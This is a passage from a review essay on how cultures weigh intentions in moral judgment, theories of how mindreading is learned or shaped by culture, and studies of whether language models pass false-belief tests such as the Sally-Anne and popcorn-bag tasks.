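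In societies one standard deviation higher in kinship intensity, the gap between judgments of intentional and accidental harm was 0.30 standard deviations smaller. The gap was 0.53 standard deviations smaller for theft, but not reliably smaller for forbidden food. In the vignettes about hitting someone, people in societies with high kinship intensity judged accidents more harshly than people elsewhere did, but judged deliberate harm about the same.

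This is a correlation across only ten societies, and some of them do not fit it well. The gap was 0.08 standard deviations in Yasawa and 1.35 in Los Angeles, as the hypothesis predicts. But it was 0.85 among the Sursurunga of Papua New Guinea, who also had one of the highest kinship intensity scores. The Himba scored lower on kinship intensity than either Yasawa or the Sursurunga, yet intent had no reliable overall effect on their judgments.

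Curtin and colleagues also searched ethnographies of 146 societies for strict liability. They found enough information on 38, of which 16 clearly had such norms, 10 were intermediate and 12 lacked them. Among the Suku of Congo, for example, a killer's side had to hand over two slaves whether or not the death was accidental. Societies with higher kinship intensity were somewhat more likely to have strict liability, but the estimate was too imprecise to establish a link. Three-quarters of the strict liability cases involved a death, so these cases are a poor guide to how people judge lesser wrongs. Barrett and Saxe add that many of these societies distinguish accidents from deliberate harm, and that their compensation rules are meant to make up for the victim's loss.

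One explanation that Curtin and colleagues offer is that thinking about people's beliefs and desires adds little where strict norms and family obligations largely determine what they do. Another is that judging only by the outcome helps keep the peace. If a man from one clan kills a man from another, both clans may agree that he did it but not on whether he meant to, so a norm of ignoring intent gives them less to fight about. These explanations have different implications, because people who follow the norm to keep the peace may still have firm opinions about what the killer intended.

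Industrialized societies differ too. *Moral mentalist or behavioralist* reports four studies that compared Euro-American and Chinese participants, with 1,339 people in total. Chinese participants were more likely to endorse strict liability and judged accidental harm more harshly than harmful intent. They were also more lenient towards people who had immoral thoughts but behaved well. To be lenient about those thoughts, participants must have noticed them. They seem to have given mental states less weight, but this doesn't mean that they were less likely to infer them. The difference was statistically linked to how strong participants thought their society's norms were. This fits the first of Curtin's explanations but doesn't show that strong norms cause the difference.

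### Will not, should not or cannot

Barrett and Saxe distinguish three ways to interpret a report that people in some society disregard mental states. People may be able to consider mental states but see too little benefit in doing so (they *will not*), they may think it rude or improper (they *should not*), or they may never have learned to think this way about wrongdoing (they *cannot*). The last possibility comes from Heyes's view that people acquire mindreading from their culture.

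Research in Madagascar is strong evidence that people there can reason about mental states, even when they think those states make no difference to an act's consequences. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* (Astuti and Bloch, 2015) draws on long fieldwork among Malagasy villagers, who believe that incest brings disaster on a whole community even if the couple did not know they were related. The same villagers care a great deal about intentions in everyday matters. If a woman kills her neighbour's chicken by mistake, she apologizes and hands over one of her own. If she does it deliberately, the village assembly may punish her. When villagers were told a story about a brother and sister who were separated at birth and later slept together, they said that the two were not at fault, because they did not know, but that terrible misfortune would still follow.

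Barrett and Saxe describe similar evidence from Fiji, an experiment by McNamara and colleagues in which indigenous Fijians on Yasawa judged accidents more harshly than Indo-Fijians and North Americans did. When the experimenters first prompted people to focus on thoughts, the Yasawans' judgments changed more than the other groups' did. A prompt could hardly have this effect on people who were unable to consider intentions. Curtin and colleagues think it also counts against the "should not" explanation, because people who were privately considering intentions and deliberately leaving them out of their judgments would not need reminding. But the prompt may also have suggested to participants that taking thoughts into account was acceptable in this setting.

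In some Pacific societies, people hold that nobody can know what others are thinking, a view anthropologists call opacity of mind. It seems natural to interpret this as a rule that people should not say what others think or feel. Among the Bosavi of Papua New Guinea, adults correct children who talk about feelings, telling them to say, for example, that someone is crying rather than sad. The Ku Waru, also of Papua New Guinea, almost never attribute a specific thought to anyone in legal disputes, and argue that only God could know why a person did wrong.

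People in these societies may still infer mental states, since a rule against talking about something doesn't show that nobody notices it. The Bosavi children must already have been thinking about feelings, or the adults would have had nothing to correct. Ku Waru parents and children mention lying and deceit much more often than North American families do, and suspecting someone of lying means supposing that he believes something other than what he says. According to Barrett and Saxe, the anthropologist Alan Rumsey concluded that the Ku Waru use the norm to remind one another not to trust what people say about their own intentions.

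Such a norm could still make people reason less about minds. Curtin and colleagues cite a study in which indigenous Fijians were less inclined than Indo-Fijians and North Americans to predict a person's actions from that person's false belief. The indigenous Fijians also said they thought less about what goes on in other people's minds. Both results suggest that the norm affects more than moral judgment, although people who think it improper to speculate about minds might be reluctant to do so in front of an experimenter.

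Distracting people in Yasawa with a second task could help to show whether they rarely think about intentions or think about them automatically and make an effort to disregard them. If they make an effort to disregard intentions, the distraction should make their judgments depend *more* on them. If they rarely think about intentions, it should make little difference or have the opposite effect.

### Carelessness

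People who judge an accident harshly may still be considering the mind of the person who caused it, since they may think that person should have been more careful. Young and Tsoi (2013), in *When Mental States Matter, When They Don’t*, describe a study in which a woman gives a peanut butter sandwich to a neighbour's child, wrongly believing that the child is allergic to almonds rather than peanuts. In one version the child dies, and in another the woman's husband eats the sandwich first. Participants blamed her nearly as much when nobody was harmed as when the child died. They blamed her much less when she had been right about the allergy. Most of the blame therefore came from her false belief, which participants thought unreasonable.

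Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin (2023) found in *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments* that outcomes also matter in their own right, especially for punishment. But different views about what is careless could explain part of the difference between cultures. Barrett and Saxe suggest that people who depend on scarce water may think it reckless to put anything into a shared well. They would then blame a man who thought the insecticide was harmless, even if they cared about his state of mind as much as people in Los Angeles do.

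But people can judge carelessness without thinking much about anyone's mind. Kupfer and colleagues point out that it is often easier to see whether someone took precautions than to work out what he intended. They cite an English case in which the court held a learner driver to the standard of a qualified one. To apply that standard, a judge needs to know how a competent driver would have handled the car, but not what the learner was thinking. Similarly, a villager who condemns the man at the well would give him the same rating whether she had concluded that he never considered the danger or simply believed that nobody should put anything in the water.

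## Arguments from cultural evolution

Curtin and colleagues suggested that strict norms leave people less need to think about beliefs. If so, a community's customs help determine whether mental-state reasoning is worth the effort. Researchers in cultural evolution study how skills and customs spread through learning and change over generations, and three of their arguments bear on this idea. Heyes and others argue that people learn to reason about minds from one another, much as they learn to read. The philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki argues that communities make their members alike and therefore easier to predict. Other researchers stress that people can copy a successful practice without knowing why it works or what the person they are copying has in mind.

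Only the arguments about likeness and copying give people a reason to use a heuristic in place of mental-state reasoning. The comparison with reading is about where the ability to reason about mental states comes from. These arguments are easy to confuse because they all attribute to culture some of what might otherwise be attributed to individual insight.

### Learning to read minds

In 2014, Heyes and the neuroscientist Chris Frith compared print reading with explicit mindreading, which is mental-state reasoning that people can put into words.

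1. Children's progress in explicit mindreading depends on how adults talk to them about mental states.
2. What infants do before they can follow such talk is not explicit mindreading.
3. Specialised brain areas don't show that people inherit mindreading genetically, because literate people also have an area specialised for written words.
4. Therefore, people acquire explicit mindreading through culture, as they acquire literacy.

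Heyes thinks that infants only submentalize, while Frith accepts that they have a simpler system for tracking minds. Strickland and Jacob criticise both of them in *Why reading minds is not like reading words*. Heyes replies that the points about infants and the brain are only preliminary, and that her positive evidence comes from studies of how adults talk to children. In her view, parents give children a chance to learn about easy mental states before hard ones and explain in conversation how mental states relate to behaviour, but they don't give lessons.

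Moore (2020), in *The cultural evolution of mind-modelling*, describes further evidence. Deaf children at a Nicaraguan school that opened in 1977 invented a sign language, which later pupils made richer. As adults, the later pupils did better on false-belief tasks than those who had learned the earlier version. Both groups had long experience of communicating, so the language itself probably made the difference. In Samoa, where it is taboo to talk about what others are thinking, most children don't pass spoken false-belief tasks until age eight, and a third of those aged 10 to 12 still do poorly.

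These results may reflect how well people can talk about minds rather than how well they can reason about them. Frith mentions that Japanese children pass spoken tests later than Western children. When asked why someone looked for his chocolate in the wrong place, the Japanese children tend to mention the situation or a social rule, such as a promise he had made. But they were not behind when they answered by pointing. Frith concludes that culture affects explicit mindreading more than implicit mindreading. The result fits Strickland and Jacob's view that cultures draw attention to different aspects of the mind while people everywhere share the same basic abilities.

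If Heyes and Frith are right, we would expect mental-state reasoning to be hard for people with little practice and to vary between communities. It doesn't follow that practised adults avoid it. A fluent reader can hardly look at a shop sign without reading it, although she spent years learning how. Frith cites research on motor skills in which a distracting task hurt beginners' performance but not that of people with enough practice. If mindreading is similar, adults may find it so easy that a heuristic would spare them no effort. The case for a trade-off must also assume that mindreading still takes effort after years of practice, and the comparison with reading doesn't show that it does.

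### Is the argument circular?

Strickland and Jacob think that nobody could learn to read minds from a teacher. They argue that to learn from what a teacher says or shows her, a child has to recognise that the teacher means to tell her something, so she must already be able to think about the teacher's intentions. Heyes replies that children may be able to learn from teaching, and even begin to learn language, before they can read minds. On her account, each ability gradually builds on the other, and she admits that from a distance such "bootstrapping looks an awful lot like circularity".

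Teaching in other animals gives her view some support. Fitzpatrick reports in *Mindshaping in nonhuman great apes* that biologists say an animal teaches if it does something only in front of a naive individual, at some disadvantage to itself, and the naive individual improves as a result. The clearest examples come from meerkats, ants and birds. We don't have to suppose that an ant recognises another ant's intentions, so at least some teaching works without mindreading. Strickland and Jacob could fairly answer that human children learn mostly from words and gestures, whose meaning depends on what the speaker intends.

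Moore offers a better solution by dividing mindreading into parts. He thinks children need to be able to track what people can see and what they are trying to do before they can learn a language. Apes can track these things too. Children learn to attribute beliefs with definite content only later, with the help of language.

Moore compares this to counting. Infants can tell apart small numbers of objects exactly and larger numbers roughly, but exact calculation with large numbers depends on number words that earlier generations invented. The Pirahã of the Amazon, whose language has no exact number words, struggle to make precise judgements about quantities above three. Sentences such as "Felix believes that Zoë is in the office" may have been a similar invention. The whole sentence can be true even if Zoë is at home, so a speaker can use it to describe a false belief accurately. Moore thinks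 such sentences let our ancestors compare people's attitudes, keep track of several layers of "she thinks that he thinks", and reason about how one object looks from different places.

People may need the language to acquire the ability but not to use it afterwards. Moore mentions that some stroke patients still pass false-belief tasks after losing the relevant grammar. He also describes an experiment in which 18 of 31 adults failed a wordless false-belief task while repeating sentences they heard, compared with 6 of 35 who tapped out a rhythm instead. This suggests that adults put beliefs into words as they reason, but repeating sentences may also have taken up more working memory, since other researchers found that tapping to a fast rhythm made people worse at the task too.

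Sperber raises a deeper problem in the discussion that followed Strickland and Jacob's article. He has never seen an account of how a creature with no notion of a representation could learn to think about what someone else's thought represents. He compares this to teaching colours to an animal that sees only in black and white. Moore's division reduces the problem but doesn't solve it, because someone who can track what people see must still learn to track what they wrongly believe.

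Apperly also compares mindreading to reading, but for a different reason. Beliefs can't be seen and decoded as letters can, but he thinks readers and mindreaders both need to find the relevant inferences, and that children may learn to do this through a kind of apprenticeship. Such an apprenticeship would help with the hardest part of inverse planning, deciding which of countless explanations to consider.

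The philosopher Armin Schulz also thinks that culture narrows the search. In *Explaining Human Mind-Reading*, he objects that Heyes's account predicts too much variation, because people in every culture read minds, though many cultures have had no writing. He thinks the rival view, that people simply inherit the ability, can't explain why cultures differ so much or why people so often misjudge one another. He proposes that people inherit some expectations about minds, but that mindreading still takes a lot of effort, and stories and institutions make it easier. Someone who grew up with the *Mahabharata*, an Indian epic, has learned to predict the hero Arjuna's behaviour from his duties as a son rather than from what he wants. If a man is the lead hunter, his neighbours can guess what he is thinking about when people discuss hunting parties.

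Schulz's account does imply a trade-off, because it includes a burden that remains after childhood. But a hunter's role can help his neighbours either guess his thoughts more quickly or predict his actions without considering his thoughts at all.

### Making people alike

In *What Is Mindshaping?*, Zawidzki asks how people cooperate with strangers on long, complicated projects, which no other primate does. The usual explanation is that humans are especially good at working out what others think. Zawidzki argues that this explanation is incomplete because of what he calls the holism problem. A person's behaviour depends on all her beliefs and desires together, so any behaviour fits endless combinations of them. The same noise may frighten one person and leave another indifferent, depending on what each knows about it.

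Even the Sally-Anne task has this problem, as Zawidzki pointed out in his book *Mindshaping* (2013). Somebody might have told Sally that Anne had moved the marble. Or Sally might know where it is but look in the basket anyway, because she knows that she is in an experiment and is pretending. His argument can be set out like this:

1. Any behaviour is compatible with endless combinations of beliefs and desires.
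2. Nobody could rule out all the alternatives quickly enough to be of use in everyday life.
3. Yet people do predict one another well enough to cooperate on a large scale.
4. Imitation, teaching and norm enforcement lead people in a community to notice similar things and want similar outcomes.
5. Therefore, people can predict one another mainly because they have become alike, and not because they are so good at inference.

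Zawidzki calls this process mindshaping. It goes on throughout life, partly because people also shape themselves to fit roles that others will understand.

Norms can make prediction easier without anyone thinking about beliefs. In the invented example below, an observer predicts what strangers will do. If she always predicts that they will follow the norm, she is right as often as they follow it. A correct prediction is worth 10 points, and, following the earlier rule, she reasons about the strangers' mental states only when the expected gain exceeds the effort.

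| Strangers who follow the norm | Accuracy if she reasons about their minds | Expected gain from reasoning | Effort | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 95% | 2.5 points | 1 point | Reason |
| 85% | 95% | 1 point | 1 point | No difference |
| 95% | 95% | 0 points | 1 point | Predict by the norm |
| 95%, and their minds are easier to read | 99% | 0.4 points | 0.2 points | Reason |

When norm-following rises from 70% to 95%, an observer who simply expects people to follow the norm predicts their behavior as well as a mindreader who is right 95% of the time. Reasoning about their mental states no longer improves her predictions, though her ability to understand people hasn't changed.

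The last row complicates matters because mindshaping should also make people's minds easier to read. If everyone wants similar things, an observer has fewer explanations to consider and is more likely to choose the right one. Reasoning could then become worthwhile again. Mindshaping therefore supports a trade-off, but it makes people reason less only if the benefit of reasoning falls faster than the effort it takes.

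Zawidzki thinks people seldom attribute beliefs and desires in everyday life. According to Huebner's (2013) review of *Mindshaping*, Zawidzki holds that such attributions are useful mainly when someone has departed from a norm and needs to explain or justify doing so. The puzzled man at the window is a similar case.

### Does mindshaping need mindreading?

Zawidzki says the main challenge to his view is to explain how people could have shaped one another to meet expectations before they could read minds. Jacob raises the same difficulty in *Could mindshaping be the bedrock of human social cognition?* To come first, mindshaping has to change people's minds and not just their behaviour, and do so without relying on mindreading. Jacob doubts that it can do both. His argument with Strickland about teachers suggests why, since a pupil who doesn't know what her teacher is trying to show her may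 copy the wrong thing.

Huebner thinks that mindshaping could have begun with simpler processes. Many animals learn to do what brings rewards and avoid what brings punishment, and other primates punish group members who ignore the local hierarchy. Infants expect people, and even boxes, to take efficient routes to their goals. Using this expectation requires some grasp of goals but not of beliefs. Huebner suggests that this sort of shaping came first, then a modest form of mindreading, then language, and finally a richer kind of mindshaping. This order seems more plausible than one in which all mindshaping precedes all mindreading.

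The evidence from apes doesn't settle the order either. Zawidzki's hypothesis implies that full reasoning about beliefs came late, so the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees should have lacked it. Yet Fitzpatrick reports experiments in which apes anticipated that someone would act on a false belief. He adds that the apes may track only where a person last encountered an object, which would be compatible with Zawidzki's hypothesis.

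Apes also conform to local customs. Researchers have recorded 39 behaviours that are common in some wild chimpanzee groups and absent in others. The females in one zoo group habitually walked with their arms crossed, which slowed them down for no obvious benefit. When two new females arrived, one soon took up the walk, and the keepers' research team later thought she had become better integrated than the other. Such cases suggest that animals can become more alike without fully understanding beliefs, but they don't show that this likeness led to human mindreading.

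Jacob's own reply is mostly about whether mindreading is too hard. He argues that people don't have to rule out every alternative before they attribute a belief. We can trust our eyes without being able to prove that they are reliable, and a child can likewise be entitled to think that Sally believes the marble is in the basket, even though somebody might have told Sally otherwise. This is a good answer to the demand that a competent child should hesitate and look for more evidence, but it doesn't explain why people's first guess is so often right. The mindshaping explanation is that people grew up with expectations similar to those of the person they are guessing about.

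### Copying without understanding

Cassava roots can release cyanide, and people in many places make them safe through a long series of steps that may include grating, soaking and cooking. A girl can learn the procedure from her aunt without knowing any chemistry or what her aunt believes about each step, and her aunt may not know why some of the steps matter. The argument from cultural learning generalises from cases like this.

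1. Many useful practices have built up over generations, and no individual could work them out alone.
2. A learner can acquire such a practice by copying someone who uses it successfully.
3. Copying often takes less effort than inferring what the other person wants and believes.
4. Therefore, people will often do better to copy than to reason about the other person's mind.

In *Representational exchange in human social learning* (2022), Charley Wu, Natalia Vélez and Fiery Cushman distinguish between copying someone's actions, inferring how valuable that person considers each action, and inferring the beliefs and rewards behind their choices. Each takes more computation than the one before but gives the learner something she can use more flexibly. Someone who sees a friend soak beans overnight can soak hers too. If she works out that he wants dinner early and believes that soaked beans cook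 faster, she can skip the soaking when she has a pressure cooker or plenty of time.

Wu and his colleagues emphasise that people can switch between copying and other ways of learning, and combine what they learn from each. They don't think copying is the main reason for human success.

*No Evidence for Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Social Learning Strategies* (Levy, Roberts-Gaal and Cushman, 2025) used a fishing game to test whether people switch strategies because of the effort. Players chose between three boats that tended to catch different kinds of fish. Only one kind was valuable at any time, and players didn't know which, but they could watch a mentor who did. Only two of the boats were available each day, so the mentor sometimes had to take a poor one.

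1. The mentor chooses a boat with a 20% chance of catching the valuable fish over one with no chance.
2. The next day he chooses a boat with an 80% chance over one with no chance.
3. Then the 80% boat is unavailable again, and he goes back to the 20% boat.
4. Now the player has to choose between the 20% boat and the 80% boat.

A player who copies the mentor's latest choice takes the 20% boat, while one who has worked out which fish the mentor wants takes the 80% boat. The 226 players in the analysis chose the 80% boat on 62% of these trials. On "festival days", the valuable fish was worth ten times as much, so players had far more reason to make the effort, but they were no more likely to choose the 80% boat.

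Levy and colleagues suggest that working out what the mentor wanted may have been too easy to be worth avoiding. That would explain why the stakes made no difference, but not why more than a third of the choices still looked like copying. They also suggest that some players weren't paying attention or couldn't make sense of the mentor's behaviour. If so, these players copied because they had no better idea, not to save effort. The absence of an effect of the stakes is a problem for the cost-benefit account, which predicted one, although a task with a harder inference might still show it.

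Copying may not always be the easier option either. Levy and colleagues point out that other primates mostly learn by working out what another animal is trying to achieve, while humans are unusually good at copying actions in detail. Fitzpatrick describes an experiment in which children and chimpanzees watched a person open a puzzle box using some unnecessary steps. When the chimpanzees could see how the box worked, they left out those steps, but children who could see this still copied them. Fitzpatrick warns that the comparison may be unfair, because the chimpanzees were watching a member of another species. Dogs also copy pointless actions when their owners demonstrate them, but not when strangers do.

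### Children and the sticker game

Copying and mindreading can also work together. In *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner*, Baimel, Juda and colleagues (2021) gave 280 children in Vancouver, aged about three to six, a game they could play either by copying an adult or by outwitting an opponent. One player divides four stickers between two baskets. The other chooses a basket, and the first player keeps the stickers in the remaining one. Each child watched two adults play three rounds, then took the first player's place for four rounds against the same opponent.

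The researchers varied what the children saw. The table gives the choice we would expect from a child who copies and from one who tries to win as many stickers as possible, along with what the children did in their first round.

| What the child saw | Copying | Trying to win stickers | Children who split evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A box hid the stickers | Nothing to copy | Even | 62% |
| An even split | Even | Even | 91% |
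| An uneven split, and the opponent took one sticker | Uneven | Uneven | 28% |
| An uneven split, and the opponent took three stickers | Uneven | Even | 28% |

The case in the last row tests whether children take their opponent's behaviour into account. Against an opponent who always takes the fuller basket, a child who divides the stickers three to one keeps only one, while an even split would get her two. Most children copied the uneven split anyway, just as often as children whose opponent had generously taken the single sticker. Their choices changed only a little over the four rounds, and older children followed the uneven example more than younger ones did.

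Before dividing the stickers, the adult also did five irrelevant things: announced that there were four stickers, counted them, tapped them, shuffled them and lined them up. Children who passed the false-belief task copied fewer of these actions. So did children who scored higher on a longer set of stories about mental states, and those whose parents rated them as better at understanding others, although the last estimate was very uncertain. Children who scored higher on a general test of cognitive ability copied more of the actions. None of the measures reliably predicted whether children made the choice that would win them the most stickers.

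So the better mentalizers still copied, but they seem to have been better at telling which actions mattered, perhaps because they better understood what the adult was trying to do. This counts against treating copying simply as a substitute for mental-state reasoning, since a learner may use such reasoning to decide what to copy. It also fits the result on general ability, which suggests that copying a long series of actions takes some skill.

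Baimel and colleagues conclude that their results favour the view that mentalizing evolved to improve cultural learning rather than to outwit rivals. The game shows that these children copied when copying lost them stickers, but it is much weaker evidence about evolution. A child who has just watched adults play an unfamiliar game may reasonably think they were showing her the rules, and the adult she had watched was still in the room. The sample was also limited to children living around one city.

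### Competition and the depth of reasoning

The rival view, often called the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, is also plausible. An animal that can predict its competitors will get more food, mates and allies. Its competitors then benefit from hiding their intentions or misleading it, which makes better prediction even more valuable. Over many generations, this arms race could produce minds that reason about what others think.

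Economists have studied when understanding others would be useful. Frith cites Nikolaus Robalino and Arthur Robson's *The economic approach to 'theory of mind'* (2012) for the point that a person's preferences carry over from one situation to another. Someone who knows those preferences can predict choices she has never seen that person make.

An observer who wants to predict which of two foods another person will choose faces 45 possible pairs if there are ten foods. If she learns a separate rule for each pair, she has to see all 45 choices before she can predict them. If she assumes that he ranks the foods consistently, she may need only nine. From his choices between his first and second favorites, his second and third, and so on down his ranking, she can work out the other 36. She will usually need more than nine, because she can't arrange to see exactly those pairs, but she still has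 a large advantage when new pairs keep coming up. If the same few pairs come up every day, learned rules soon do just as well. The advantage comes from representing desires, so it doesn't explain why anyone would need to represent false beliefs.

Competition gives animals a reason to represent beliefs, but not endless layers of them. In a game of hide-and-seek with two bushes, a child who hides out of habit always chooses the left one. A seeker who knows this looks left. A hider who expects that goes right, and a seeker who expects her to go right looks there. A hider who thinks one step further goes left again, where the simplest seeker will find her. The extra step makes her safer only if she knows how far the seeker has thought. If 70% of seekers look left and 30% have thought far enough to look right, a hider escapes 70% of the time by going right and only 30% of the time by going left.

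Marie Devaine, Guillaume Hollard and Jean Daunizeau simulated the evolution of players with different recursive depths in *Theory of Mind: Did Evolution Fool Us?* (2014). They found that natural selection could keep depth limited even if deeper reasoning made no extra biological demands. In competitive games, very sophisticated players couldn't fully exploit simpler ones, partly because they had more to learn about their opponents. Cooperative games favoured less sophisticated players. This would help to explain why people in guessing games reason only a step or two ahead, although the results of such models depend on which games the simulated players play and how often.

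### Evidence that could separate the accounts

All these accounts could be partly true. Competition may have favoured people who could predict their rivals, language may have made the ability more powerful, and children may still use it mostly to learn from adults. We also can't infer from an ability's origin how often people use it now.

Researchers could test the comparison with reading by varying how much adults talk to children about minds while keeping the total amount of conversation the same. Moore describes a partial test in which experimenters talked to three-year-olds about deceptive objects, such as an eraser that looked like a car. Some kinds of conversation improved the children's answers on a spoken false-belief task. A better test would also include a task that requires no words. Improvement on both tasks would strengthen Heyes and Frith's case, whereas improvement on only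 the spoken task might mean that the children had learned to talk about beliefs they could already represent.

Research on mindshaping needs an experiment that tests whether similarity between people lets others predict them from the norm alone or makes their minds easier to read. Participants could predict the choices of people in two groups, one in which 70% follow a norm and one in which 95% do, and pay a small fee whenever they want to find out what someone knows. If participants rely on the norm alone, they should pay less often in the second group and mispredict the few people who break the norm. If similarity makes minds easier to read, they should predict the norm-breakers better too.

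The sticker game could help decide between cultural learning and competition if adults and children in several societies played it for much longer. Baimel and colleagues argue that people have to learn the local norms before they can exploit others at the edges of those norms. Four rounds may be too few to learn them. On their account, better mentalizers should begin to win more stickers only once they know the game well. The Machiavellian hypothesis predicts an advantage as soon as they have seen how their opponent chooses, whatever the adult before them did.

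## What question-and-answer tests show about language models

A language model that gives the right answer about Sally's marble may have worked out what she saw, or it may have completed a familiar kind of story. Its training text very probably includes the Sally-Anne task and papers that explain the correct answer. Researchers have therefore written new stories, changed details that should reverse the answer, trained models on the tests, and looked at what happens inside the models.

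### The dispute of 2023 and 2024

The dispute began when Kosinski (2023), in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, reported scores on 40 false-belief tasks. One version of OpenAI's GPT-3 solved about 40% of them, and a version from January 2022 solved 70%. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) still quotes his finding that the next version, davinci-003, solved 93%, about the level of a nine-year-old.

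After reviewers criticised the tasks, Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, made them much harder to pass. Each task now had eight stories: one about a false belief, three similar ones in which the character was not mistaken, and reversed versions of all four. To pass a task, a model had to answer all 16 prompts correctly, two for each story. The score of davinci-003 fell to 20%, while the June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks.

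Part of that fall comes from the scoring. If a model gets each prompt right 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will get all 16 right only about 19% of the time (0.9¹⁶). On the same assumption, GPT-4's 75% corresponds to about 98% on single prompts. These figures are rough, because mistakes probably cluster in certain stories. Still, a score of 20% doesn't mean davinci-003 got most answers wrong.

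Kosinski compared GPT-4 with six-year-olds from past studies, who had not answered his 16 prompts. He added the true-belief stories to catch models that always assume the character is wrong, a shortcut that Fabricius and his co-workers suspect young children use. The models may therefore have faced a stricter test than the children. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) call for further controls to rule out associative learning, as researchers on animal minds try to do.

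In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) made small changes to Kosinski's original stories and gave them to GPT-3.5. One story was about Sam and a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", which is also Gurney and Marsella's main example. When Sam couldn't see inside the bag, GPT-3.5 correctly completed the story by saying she believed it held chocolate. It gave the same answer with 95% probability when the bag was transparent, 98% when Sam couldn't read, 97% when a friend she believed had told her to ignore the label, and 87% when she had filled the bag and written the label herself.

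Natalie Shapira and her colleagues ran a wider set of such tests in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023). Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from the people around him. Hu and colleagues report that the models in this study failed on altered items, which suggested that shallow heuristics could explain their successes.

Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than an average score. A machine that answers a hundred questions like 5 × 5 correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261 has probably memorised answers, and a score of 99% would hide this. But many people who know how to multiply would get 213 × 261 wrong in their heads, so a failure is good evidence that a machine lacks the method only if the altered question isn't harder in some other way.

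### A transparent bag, step by step

In the transparent version, the bag is made of clear plastic, so anyone can see the popcorn inside. Sam finds the bag, which she has never seen before, and reads the label. The model is then asked what she believes is inside.

In most stories of this kind, a character reads a misleading label and believes it. A model that has learned this association will answer "chocolate", whether or not the bag is transparent. A model that tracks what Sam perceives has to take several steps:

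1. The bag is transparent, so anyone who looks at it can see what it holds.
2. Sam reads the label, so she must be looking at the bag.
3. She therefore sees popcorn.
4. She trusts her eyes more than the label.
5. She believes that the bag holds popcorn.

The transparent bag is therefore a diagnostic item. But a model could also answer "popcorn" by just reporting what is in the bag, as three-year-olds tend to do. The table shows why researchers need more than one version of the test.

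| What the answer follows | Ordinary bag | Transparent bag | Ordinary bag, and a trusted friend has told Sam what it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label | Chocolate | Chocolate | Chocolate |
| What the bag holds | Popcorn | Popcorn | Popcorn |
| What Sam has seen and heard | Chocolate | Popcorn | Popcorn |

GPT-3.5's answers to the belief question followed the first row, but they also depended on how Ullman asked. When the last sentence said that Sam was delighted to have found the bag and loved eating what was in it, the most likely completion was "popcorn". In an earlier version of the text, an accidental double space changed this to "chocolate". If the model had determined what Sam could see, an extra space should not have changed its answer.

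*Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2024) describes tests meant to find which step goes wrong. On stories about transparent containers, GPT-3.5 was right 22% of the time and GPT-4 20%. Adding that anyone could see inside made almost no difference. Adding that the character looked at the container raised the scores to 37% and 40%. When the story also said that she recognised what was inside, GPT-3.5 scored 54% and GPT-4 90%. GPT-4 scored only 27% when the story instead said that she recognised what the container *said*, so the extra words alone don't explain its improvement.

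GPT-4 could evidently infer what a character believes when told what she recognises, but it often failed to infer that she recognises what is inside a container from the fact that the container is transparent. Kosinski's results fit this pattern. In one of his control stories, Sam opens the popcorn bag and looks inside before reading the label, and GPT-4 gave the right answer 88.5% of the time. However, when a story says what Sam recognised, GPT-4 doesn't have to infer it from what she could see, so the high scores are weak evidence that it was tracking her perception.

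*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model trained only on text has never seen a transparent bag. This can't fully explain the difficulty, because such a model has read a great deal about windows and glass jars, but it raises the possibility that the model has trouble with transparency rather than with reasoning about minds.

### People fail some altered items too

Ullman assumed that his changes would not trouble anyone with a theory of mind. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) checked this assumption in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*. On the standard false-belief stories, both people and models scored almost perfectly, even when the stories were new. The researchers then gave altered stories to another 757 people, one story each.

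In the standard story, Lucy puts a carton of juice in the cupboard and leaves, and Mia moves it to the fridge. According to the supplement to *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), about 150 people read each type of altered story. People did badly when the containers were transparent, and when the juice was moved from the top of the cupboard to the top of the fridge, where Lucy could see it as soon as she looked round. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed these two versions too. Both people and models often expected Lucy to look where she had left the juice. People did well when Mia had phoned to say she was going to move the juice, and when the question was about where Mia would look, but the models also failed the version with the phone call.

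The phone call is therefore better evidence of a difference between people and these models than the transparent containers are. Strachan and colleagues note that people struggled when Lucy could learn about the move only after she came back, but not when she already knew. It is also debatable whether those people were wrong, because someone who left the juice in the cupboard may well walk straight back there out of habit, even if she could see the juice elsewhere by looking round. The popcorn-bag question is about what Sam believes, so it avoids this problem, but Strachan and colleagues tested people only on stories about moved objects.

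### Two standards for a machine

Hu and colleagues think the dispute has lasted because researchers apply two standards without saying which. The first, *behaviour-matching*, is whether a model infers the same mental state from an action as people do. The second, *computation-matching*, is whether it uses the same method to infer it. A model that looks up products in a stored table gives the same answers as someone who multiplies, for every problem in the table, but it doesn't use the same method. Kosinski's scores are mostly about behaviour, whereas Ullman altered the tests to try to find out about the computation.

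A stricter form of computation-matching requires the shared method to be a form of inverse planning. An observer might instead use another method, such as imagining what she would do in the other person's place or linking visible features directly to mental states.

Hu and colleagues prefer computation-matching as a standard because nobody could list every behaviour that theory of mind makes possible. But a test records only answers, and Hu and colleagues describe several ways answers can mislead.

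A model can give the right answer for the wrong reason. Suppose Anne leaves a fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom without Anne seeing. If asked where Anne will look for the fork, a model could correctly answer "kitchen" just because forks are usually kept there. A model may also learn the answers to published trick questions, without changing its general method, if a company keeps updating it on the questions people send. Hu and colleagues call this "training away". A later model's success with the popcorn bag would then be little evidence that its general method had improved. Hu and colleagues recommend testing open models that nobody changes after the test is published.

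A model can also answer wrongly because of an item's wording rather than a failure to reason about mental states. One of Shapira's items introduces a mislabelled hard drive with the word "confusingly", which may lead a reader to expect that somebody will be confused. Readers generally assume that a writer mentions things because they matter. In a live scene, nobody would notice that Sam can't taste what is in a closed bag, but if a story says so, a reader may conclude that she has to rely on the label. Shapira and her colleagues suspected that training models to be cooperative makes this worse by leading them to pay too much attention to the false label.

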